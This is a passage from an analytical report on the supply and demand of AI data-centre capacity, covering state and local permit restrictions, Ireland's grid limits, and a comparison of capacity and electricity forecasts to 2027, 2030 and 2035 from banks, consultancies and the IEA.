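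The Maine figure can't be complete. The vetoed bill covered only sites above 20 MW, and Mills vetoed it to save the project in Jay, so that project must have been larger than 20 MW. SemiAnalysis presumably left it out as too speculative. If so, its reply is partly circular, because projects that opponents stop early will always look speculative afterwards.

The reply also dates from June, before New York and Texas acted. New York fits the argument fairly well because it has few very large sites and little spare power. Texas doesn't, because it has the most planned AI construction of any state and its order stopped 17 sites that had completed everything else. In September, the board of Loudoun County, in the middle of Northern Virginia's cluster, also voted to pause new applications, according to a report listed beside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.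 Restrictions have clearly reached important data-centre locations. So far they have mostly delayed projects there by months, and SemiAnalysis is probably still right that they will reduce the 2026 total only slightly.

The risk is greater from 2028 onward, because supply for those years depends partly on projects that are now at an early stage. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a large surplus of such projects, so the industry can lose many without running short. The surplus offers less protection if whole states with spare power block new data centres, because extra land elsewhere does not help without electricity.

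### Federal efforts to speed up permits

The federal government, by contrast, has tried to speed up permitting. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, for AI data centres that need more than 100 MW and the power plants and lines that serve them. It directed agencies to look for exemptions from environmental review, offer federal land, and ease the rules under the main pollution laws. The Department of Energy picked four of its own sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

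Building on federal land mostly avoids county zoning boards, where opponents are strongest. Elsewhere the order does little, because counties decide zoning and states issue most air permits. At Project Jupiter, a state land office refused the pipeline's route, and the federal regulator stopped the fast procedure because a state office had not signed off. The federal government can shorten its own reviews, but a project that needs several approvals must still wait for the slowest one.

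### Ireland's limits

American restrictions are too new to have shown much effect on capacity, but Ireland has had restrictions for longer. Data centres used 5% of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, according to Marciniak's *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Most are around Dublin, where the grid is congested. In 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to judge new applications by location and by whether the site could supply its own power, and the grid operator in effect stopped offering new connections around Dublin until about 2028.

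Electricity use by Ireland's data centres rose 31% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. It kept growing after the limits began because companies that already had contracts went on filling their sites, and the total rise over the three years was 73%. The annual increase also shrank in absolute terms, from 31% of 2021 consumption in the first year to 16% in the third.

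The regulator expects contracts already signed to raise the share to 31% by 2034. The limit on new connections therefore took years to have an effect and did not reduce the share. If American states followed the same pattern, a moratorium in 2027 would affect capacity most around 2030.

In 2025 Ireland moved from refusing new data centres to setting conditions for them. Each one must now provide generation or storage equal to the most power it could take from the grid, and must add renewable supply. If generation cost $2,000 per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt site would need $2 billion of it, or 4% of the site's $50 billion cost. A rich company can afford that if it can get the turbines.

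### Does the capacity move?

Some developers redesign a refused project and keep the site. In 2024 a Chilean court partly annulled the approval for a Google data centre in Santiago over its effect on an aquifer, and Google announced a new design with air cooling, as Beale did in Tucson. Other developers move a short distance. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and builders turned to Johor, just over the Malaysian border, partly because of the pause and partly for the cheap land and power.

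Moving a refused data centre elsewhere delays it, even when the move succeeds. Suppose American developers would otherwise open 20 GW a year, and refusals force a tenth of that to start again elsewhere and open two years late. After two years, capacity would be 4 GW below plan, and the gap would stay at that size for as long as the refusals continued. If the refused projects were never built anywhere, the gap would be 10 GW after five years and still growing.

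The real loss could be smaller in both cases, because chips, turbines and electricians that one site cannot use can go to another. When these are what the industry lacks, a refusal mostly changes where capacity is built. Refusals reduce the total only when sites with permission and power are scarcer than equipment. A long moratorium in Texas would therefore matter more than bans in a dozen states with no large projects.

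A company that Dublin turned away would have found it little easier to build in London. Marciniak reports that data centres in West London have helped use up local grid capacity, and that from 2022 some housing developers there learned they might wait until 2037 for electricity.

The Gulf has fewer of these obstacles because its governments can assign land and power without a local vote. The United Arab Emirates has planned a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. But Gulf sites need Washington's permission to import advanced chips. The region is also less safe. Iran fired at Bahrain in July 2026, according to officials cited in ABC News headlines. In Epoch AI's counts, the largest AI sites outside the United States were still much smaller than the American ones, which suggests that few projects rejected in the United States have moved abroad so far.

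China does not gain data-centre capacity when an American county refuses a project, although technology companies and their supporters often warn that blocking data centres gives China an advantage. American export rules keep the best chips out of China, so a project refused in Texas cannot move there, and China already has idle data centres that it lacks the chips to fill. It would gain only in relative terms, if refusals held back American capacity by more than the few gigawatts in these examples.

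## Forecasts of capacity needed: to 2027, to 2030 and beyond

Forecasting a glut or shortage of data-centre capacity requires estimates of both how much customers will want and how much builders will finish. MacCarthy cites a Morgan Stanley analysis that has both for 2027. The bank expects customers worldwide to want about 56 GW of new capacity and builders to energise 51 GW. Most forecasters publish only one of the two estimates, so readers compare it with another forecaster's estimate of the other, which may cover a different region or measure gigawatts differently.

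### Four ways to make a forecast

The simplest method starts from chip shipments. JPMorgan expects makers to ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027. If each needed as much site power as a Blackwell chip, about 2.17 kW, together they would need 50.6 GW. That is an upper limit, because many AI chips are smaller and some will replace old ones. The International Energy Agency (IEA) also relies on near-term server shipments, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. Chipmakers know their orders a year or so ahead, so the method works well over short periods. But in a shortage, buyers order more than they want, which inflates the forecast.

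Other forecasters start from what customers pay for AI. If Anthropic keeps spending the same share of its revenue on computing, and a gigawatt must earn $12.3 billion a year, the revenue Cape Fear Advisors projects for the company over the next four quarters would pay for 3.9 GW in the low case and 9.1 GW in the high case. This method comes closest to measuring what users will pay for at prices that cover the cost. But it is very sensitive to growth rates, so the range is wide even for one company over one year.

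Requests for grid connections give the largest figures for capacity needed. Fortune (2026) reports that about 90% of the 474 GW waiting for connections in Texas, or roughly 427 GW, was for data centres. If 11–19% of those requests are real, the range of the three estimates for McKinsey's national total, for Texas and for Ohio, Texas will need 47–81 GW. The forecast depends more on the forecaster's guess about duplicates than on the requests themselves.

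The fourth method extends a trend. Chen and colleagues assumed that six large companies would expand their sites by 15%, 25% or 35% a year, then adjusted for the share of AI work at each company. In this forecast, the six companies' electricity use rises from 118 terawatt-hours in 2024 to between 239 and 295 in 2030, or about 12–17% a year. The narrow range reflects only the three growth rates that the researchers chose. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres worldwide grew 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's April 2026 report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

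### Ignored, delayed or never built

Forecasts based on chips or trends usually ignore shortages of power, equipment and permits. That is reasonable for estimating what customers want, but it would be a mistake to read the results as forecasts of construction.

The IEA treats shortages mainly as a delay. In April 2026 it projected that the world's data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, almost the same as the 945 it had projected a year earlier, even though it expected the largest technology companies to raise their investment by 75% in 2026. It thought bottlenecks made faster growth less likely before 2030, but that current spending to remove them could speed up growth afterwards. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) calls the bottlenecks "speed bumps" and lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and the packaging that joins chips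 together.

McDonald (2026), in *Data center power*, treats them as a ceiling. McDonald, an analyst at the investment manager Janus Henderson, used AI models to search company reports and official filings for American projects with signed connections, verified on-site power or physical progress. He found 259 projects totalling 157.4 GW. Weighting each by its chance of getting power reduced the total to 112.1 GW, of which he expects 84.7 GW by 2030. He appears to expect the other 27.4 GW to open after that cut-off.

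McDonald's figures don't establish his conclusion that the main risk is too little capacity, because he compares what developers announced with what they will finish and doesn't make his own forecast of demand. If customers wanted only 70 GW, finishing 54% of the announced projects would still leave a surplus.

Morgan Stanley combines a demand forecast that ignores constraints with a supply forecast that includes them. Its analysts estimate how much power American data centres will need through 2028 to run the chips they expect makers to sell, then subtract what developers can get. They have revised the result several times:

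| Morgan Stanley's estimate | Power needed | Short after workarounds | Implied supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 65 GW | 13 GW | 52 GW |
| June 2026 | 67.6 GW | 11 GW | 57 GW |
| Autumn 2026 | about 94 GW | 32 GW | 62 GW |

The November 2025 figures come from *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power*, a news story. The June figures are less certain because they come from Waggs (2026), *Can the grid deliver the watts the chips have already ordered?*, an unofficial newsletter that reproduces a client workbook. The autumn gap, 34% of what developers need, comes from EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026). The workarounds include gas turbines, fuel cells and converted cryptocurrency mines.

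On these figures, the expected shortage almost tripled between June and the autumn, even though the bank raised its forecast of power supply by about 5 GW. The shortage grew because the bank also raised its forecast of demand by about 26 GW, reflecting higher expected chip sales. The increase is therefore not evidence that American power projects went badly wrong over the summer.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

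In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that half of the American grid would probably be powering the "digital-Internet economy" within a decade. They assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times what a typical machine used. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculated that they had overstated the internet's electricity use about eightfold. In 2010 data centres used around 2% of American electricity. Huber and Mills had also counted home and office computers and chip factories, but even with those included, the total was still far below half.

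The US Environmental Protection Agency made a more careful forecast for Congress in 2007. American data centres had used about 61 terawatt-hours in 2006, and the agency expected them to use more than 100 by 2011 if efficiency kept improving at its usual pace. Actual use in 2010 was probably 67–86 terawatt-hours. The recession slowed server sales, and companies learned to run several programs on one machine. The agency had also modelled better management of servers and cooling, and actual use was closer to those scenarios.

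For most of the 2010s, data centres' electricity use barely grew. By one estimate, the computing done in the world's data centres rose about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose 6%. Forecasters came to expect slow growth. In 2016 the Berkeley laboratory projected that American data centres would use about 73 terawatt-hours in 2020, but they were already using about 76 in 2018 and used 176 in 2023.

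The forecasts from 1999 and 2007 were therefore too high, and the one from 2016 was too low. In 2007 and 2016, forecasters extrapolated recent trends just before those trends changed. Forecasts made during a boom deserve the same suspicion.

The laboratory's 2024 report by Shehabi and colleagues projected 325–580 terawatt-hours for 2028, which would require growth of 13–27% a year from 2023. Growth since then has been within that range, and near its top in the United States. Worldwide use grew 17% in 2025, as the IEA had projected. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that grid power supplied to US data centres rose 25% in 2025 to 64.4 GW, more than S&P's analysts had forecast that June.

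S&P's figure of 64.4 GW is easy to misread as average use. Sites that drew that much all year would use 564 terawatt-hours, more than the IEA's total of 485 for the whole world in 2025. S&P includes cryptocurrency mines, and it must be counting something closer to peak supply than average use. Its growth rate can be compared with Berkeley's range, but its level can't.

Recent forecasters have mostly raised their estimates. In December 2025 BloombergNEF forecast that American data-centre demand would reach 106 GW in 2035, 36% more than it had forecast seven months before, according to MishTalk's *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035?*, a blog post that quotes Bloomberg. Morgan Stanley's *Powering GenAI* (January 2024) forecast that generative AI would use 224 terawatt-hours in 2027, an average of 26 GW. The bank now expects builders to power up twice that much new capacity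 in 2027 alone, although not all of it is for AI and no site runs at full power all year. The 2024 report recommended 14 shares that stood to benefit, and it discloses that the bank seeks business from companies it covers.

### The forecasts side by side

| Source | Date | Region | Quantity | Treatment of constraints | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Gerstner, quoted by Ontiveros and colleagues | October 2026 | World | 25 GW added in 2027 | Expects them to halve construction | Technology investor |
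| Ontiveros and colleagues | October 2026 | World | 50 GW added in 2027 | Delays judged site by site | Sell the data |
| Morgan Stanley, cited by MacCarthy | October 2026 | World | 2027: 56 GW wanted, 51 GW energised. 2028: 86 GW wanted, 68 GW energised | Ignored in demand, a limit on supply | Finances builders |
| Morgan Stanley, cited by EconoTimes | October 2026 | US | 32 GW short by 2028 | The same | The same |
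| Morgan Stanley, cited by EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026) | November 2026 | World | 316 GW of IT load in 2030 | A risk to the forecast | The same |
| McKinsey | 2026 | US | 121 GW of IT load in 2030 | Moderate delays | Advises builders and utilities |
| McDonald | January 2026 | US | 84.7 GW added by 2030 | A ceiling | Manages investments |
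| IEA, cited by Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* | November 2026 | World | About 1,000 terawatt-hours used in 2030 | Mainly a delay | None, as governments fund it |
| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | Six companies worldwide | 239–295 terawatt-hours used in 2030 | Ignored | One works at Meta |

### To 2027

Gerstner's forecast of 25 GW for 2027 covers the world, while McDonald's 24.9 GW covers only the United States. Morgan Stanley puts the American share of the world's AI computing at 55%, according to 李 in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险*, a Chinese news article. At that share, McDonald's estimate implies about 45 GW worldwide, which supports SemiAnalysis's forecast rather than Gerstner's.

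Estimates of existing capacity differ by more than the forecasts for 2027 do. Ontiveros and colleagues say that the world had built about 50 GW in total up to 2024, while Morgan Stanley expects 136 GW of IT load by the end of 2026. If both counted the same things, builders would have added 86 GW in two years, far more than anyone has reported. Morgan Stanley must include many server rooms or smaller sites that SemiAnalysis leaves out.

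Gerstner was also responding to a SemiAnalysis chart that showed 43 GW, not 50. The 50 GW figure may be a later revision or may include ordinary data centres. He called his estimate a hunch, and it leaves very little room for capacity beyond the 24 GW at the 40 campuses that SemiAnalysis lists as well advanced. But Ontiveros and colleagues say that hundreds of other sites are also at an advanced stage.

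Spending forecasts give the doubters some support, however. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 50 GW would cost $2.5 trillion. TrendForce expects the largest American and Chinese builders to spend a little over $1.5 trillion in 2027, enough for about 30 GW. Neoclouds and other developers will add to that, and ordinary data centres cost less than AI ones. Owners may also connect buildings to power in 2027 and install many of the chips in 2028. Even so, the spending looks too small to fill 50 GW with new chips. Between 30 and 50 GW seems likely, with the chips arriving more slowly than the power.

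Forecasters disagree about what will run short. Bryant reports that Morgan Stanley's analysts think makers are producing more chips than there are powered places to put them. SemiAnalysis thinks memory and processor chips may replace data centres as the main shortage in 2027–28. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last at least until the end of 2027. JPMorgan's 23.3 million chips would fill 50.6 GW only if each needed as much power as a Blackwell. If the average chip needed two-thirds as much, they would fill 34 GW, which would support SemiAnalysis's view that there could be more data-centre space than chips to fill it. Morgan Stanley and SemiAnalysis may both be right in different places, because a spare data hall in one country doesn't help an American company waiting for a substation to power its servers.

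If customers want 56 GW in 2027, none of these estimates implies a glut. Customers would be 6 GW short on SemiAnalysis's figure and 31 GW short on Gerstner's. Gerstner's doubt that companies can build quickly is a reason to expect a longer shortage. The 56 GW figure is the weak point, because demand depends on the price of capacity and on whether investors keep funding AI companies.

### To 2030

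Morgan Stanley expects customers to want 86 GW in 2028 and builders to energise 68 GW. The shortage at the end of 2028 would be 18 GW if the 86 GW includes the 5 GW that customers couldn't get in 2027, and 23 GW if it doesn't. Both are smaller than the 32 GW shortage the bank expects in the United States alone, but the American figure also covers 2026, and some chips that can't be powered in America will go abroad. Partly for that reason, the bank has cut its estimate of the American share of computing from 60% to 55%.

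The bank's 2030 forecast is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Growing from 136 GW to 316 GW takes 180 GW of additions in four years. If 119 GW of that arrives in 2027 and 2028, only 61 GW is left for 2029 and 2030, or about 30 GW a year. Either the bank expects construction to fall by more than half after 2028, or the two analyses measure capacity differently. If the 119 GW is total site power at a PUE of 1.3 and the 2030 forecast counts only IT load, the comparable figure is about 92 GW, and additions would slow only modestly.

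McKinsey's 84 GW and McDonald's 84.7 GW also measure different things. Both are forecasts of American capacity added by 2030, but McKinsey counts IT load, which it says needs about 120 GW of total power, while McDonald counts power supply. At a PUE of 1.3, McDonald's 84.7 GW would run about 65 GW of computers, 19 GW less than McKinsey expects. Together, the forecasts suggest that builders would miss about a fifth of what McKinsey calls demand.

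But McKinsey's demand figure is partly a construction forecast. McKinsey regards growth to 2030 as fairly certain because of announced projects, connection agreements and the spending plans of hyperscalers and other builders, all of which show what companies intend to build. If those companies are overbuilding, McKinsey's estimate of demand is too high as well. The 121 GW is therefore good evidence about supply but much weaker evidence that users will pay for it.

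The IEA's latest figure, in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, is about 1,000 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) summarises it in its headline. To compare that with a capacity forecast takes one more step:

electricity used = IT capacity × PUE × average load × 8,760 hours

Morgan Stanley's forecast implies that IT capacity would average about 286 GW during 2030. With a PUE of 1.3 and computers drawing half their rated power, this capacity would use about 1,630 terawatt-hours, well above the IEA's total. The two forecasts agree only if computers draw 31% of their rated power on average, which is low for busy AI sites. On the same assumptions, McKinsey's 121 GW would use about 690 terawatt-hours in the United States alone, leaving little of the IEA's total for China, Europe and the rest of the world.

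The IEA's investment forecast also implies less capacity than Morgan Stanley's forecast of 180 GW. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026) reports that the agency expects investors to put about $4 trillion into data centres by 2030, with three-quarters of the growth going to AI. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 80 GW, while 180 GW would cost $9 trillion.

The IEA has no data or financing to sell, and its 2025 forecast was accurate for the first year, but its total is probably too low, because construction would have to slow soon for it to be right. It expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to grow 25% a year, tripling between 2025 and 2030, after growing 50% in 2025. It also reports that the capacity of 93 large AI sites it monitors by satellite has grown tenfold in two years, and 金融界 puts the power demand of fewer than 100 AI-only projects at 50 GW, about Britain's peak.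 Morgan Stanley's forecast is probably too high, because investors were becoming less willing in autumn 2026 to lend the money it would require.

Part of the gap depends on how much power developers generate on site. McDonald expects 30 GW of on-site power at American data centres by 2030, including 10.7 GW in 2027, the peak year in his forecast. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas power worldwide by 2030, and found in April that developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of American projects. McDonald also counts nuclear and mixed systems, but his 2027 peak still looks optimistic. If half of that year's on-site power came a year late, his total for 2027 would fall to 19.6 GW and his total for 2028 would rise to about 20 GW.

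### To 2035 and later

McKinsey models three scenarios to 2035. In the "accelerated" scenario, better chips and software lead more people to use AI, and the industry avoids supply shortages. In the "continued" one, present trends persist with moderate bottlenecks. In the "constrained" one, supply limits, regulation and public opposition slow adoption. Community opposition led developers to postpone 4 GW of projects in the first quarter of 2026.

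McKinsey's scenarios are not much use for judging whether the industry will overbuild, because supply and demand move together in each. They leave out the combinations needed for a glut (easy construction and disappointing demand) or a long shortage (difficult construction and strong demand).

McKinsey's main scenario has American IT load growing about sevenfold by 2035, from roughly 37 GW to 260 GW. McKinsey describes growth as slower after 2030. The annual percentage rate does fall, from 27% to about 16%, but the load added each year rises from 17 GW to 28 GW. BloombergNEF's forecast of 106 GW for 2035 is lower than McKinsey's figure for 2030, though it is now a year old.

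The pace of chip improvement matters most over this period. Suppose operators replace chips steadily, and each new generation doubles the work done per watt every two years. Existing sites could then do about 41% more computing each year without any new power. For the gigawatts to grow 16% a year as well, demand for computing would have to grow about 65% a year. If that demand is fixed, the speed of improvement changes the answer a great deal:

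| Work per watt doubles every | Yearly growth in gigawatts | American IT load in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4% | about 145 GW |
| Two years | 16% | about 260 GW |
| Three years | 31% | about 460 GW |

In practice, demand would not stay fixed, because faster chips make computing cheaper and people use more of it. McKinsey's accelerated scenario relies on that response. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy demand from AI* assumes the opposite in its "High Efficiency" case, where better hardware and software reduce electricity use. Its other two alternatives are "Lift-Off", with rapid adoption, and "Headwinds", with slow adoption and bottlenecks. Across the cases, electricity use in 2035 ranges from about 700 to more than 1,700 terawatt-hours. Whether McKinsey or the IEA is right about efficiency depends on whether a 1% fall in the price of computing raises its use by more than 1%.

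The IEA estimates that the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but also finds that video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more electricity than a simple text reply. A user who switches from a text reply to a task that needs 1,000 times as much electricity would cancel three years of such gains. That switch happens only once per task, while efficiency keeps improving, so growth after 2030 would need people to keep finding heavier uses.

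How much demand builders can meet depends partly on new power plants. McKinsey expects solar panels with batteries to keep growing but doesn't expect small nuclear reactors or new kinds of geothermal plant to matter much before the mid-2030s. In its main scenario, data centres would need about 36 GW of additional power a year after 2030, at a PUE of 1.3. 李 cites an estimate by the think tank CSIS that America's skilled workforce can install only 10–20 GW of gas plants a year, and that the country needs more than 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030. Data centres also compete with other customers for those plants. Reaching McKinsey's figure for 2035 would therefore require building power supply much faster than today, or data centres that use less power at peak times.

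Slow adoption is harder to forecast because companies plan to do much more with AI than they have achieved so far. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, about a third of companies were scaling up AI and 39% reported some effect on operating profit. McKinsey also found that 71% of organisations report negative outcomes from using AI. Spending by AI developers has grown much faster than one would expect from these figures, and a few heavy users can fill many data centres. If businesses in general haven't found profitable uses by 2030, those few users will have to support an industry about three times its present size.

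### If late capacity arrives as demand slows

Bryant can see why some experts think bottlenecks help the boom, since they stop capacity from outrunning demand. Morgan Stanley's figures allow a rough test. Suppose builders plan to open what customers want in 2027 and 2028, then plan another 86 GW for each of 2029 and 2030. Customers' demand for new capacity falls by half in 2029, to 43 GW a year, and builders plan nothing new for 2031. Shortages of power and equipment hold openings to 51 GW in 2027 and at most 68 GW a year afterwards. Everything after 2028 is invented. The table shows the surplus at the end of each year, with shortages as negative numbers:

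| Gigawatts | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0 | 0 | 43 | 86 | 43 |
| Constraints, late projects all open | −5 | −23 | 2 | 27 | 43 |
| Constraints, late projects cancelled after 2030 | −5 | −23 | 2 | 27 | −16 |

The constraints reduce the surplus in 2030 from 86 GW to 27 GW, but by the end of 2031 it is 43 GW, the same as without them, unless developers cancel the late projects. The delays postpone part of the surplus by a year or two, and customers are also short of capacity in 2027 and 2028. If developers cancel the 59 GW still unopened after 2030, the surplus disappears within a year. If demand never slowed, customers would be 59 GW short at the end of 2030.

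There would also be little warning of the surplus. The capacity shortage in the example is largest at the end of 2028, a year before the surplus appears. Rents would be high then, and lenders could easily justify another campus.

Delays have started to push capacity into the years when demand is least certain. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026) reports that about 5 GW of American capacity may open in 2029, a year late. That is small beside the 68 GW Morgan Stanley expects worldwide in 2028. The 27.4 GW of American capacity that misses McDonald's 2030 cut-off is a bigger concern because it would arrive when forecasts disagree most.

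It is unclear whether developers would cancel late projects. The non-cancellable leases that tenants signed in 2026 make the sites more likely to open, although some contracts let tenants leave if a site is late. Bryant reports BloombergNEF's finding that first-time developers are building almost half of the American pipeline by capacity, and they are the most likely to be late and the least able to finish without a tenant. Much of the late capacity could be cancelled in a slowdown, and its lenders would lose money.

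Chip suppliers might feel the effects before any hall stood empty. According to 李, Morgan Stanley's analysts think that when projects slip, customers will use up the parts they already have and then cut later orders. They expect this to hurt makers of memory, optical parts and power-management chips more than Nvidia or Broadcom, which can see more clearly where their chips will go. Cancelled orders for parts could therefore mean that customers wanted less computing or only that their buildings were late.
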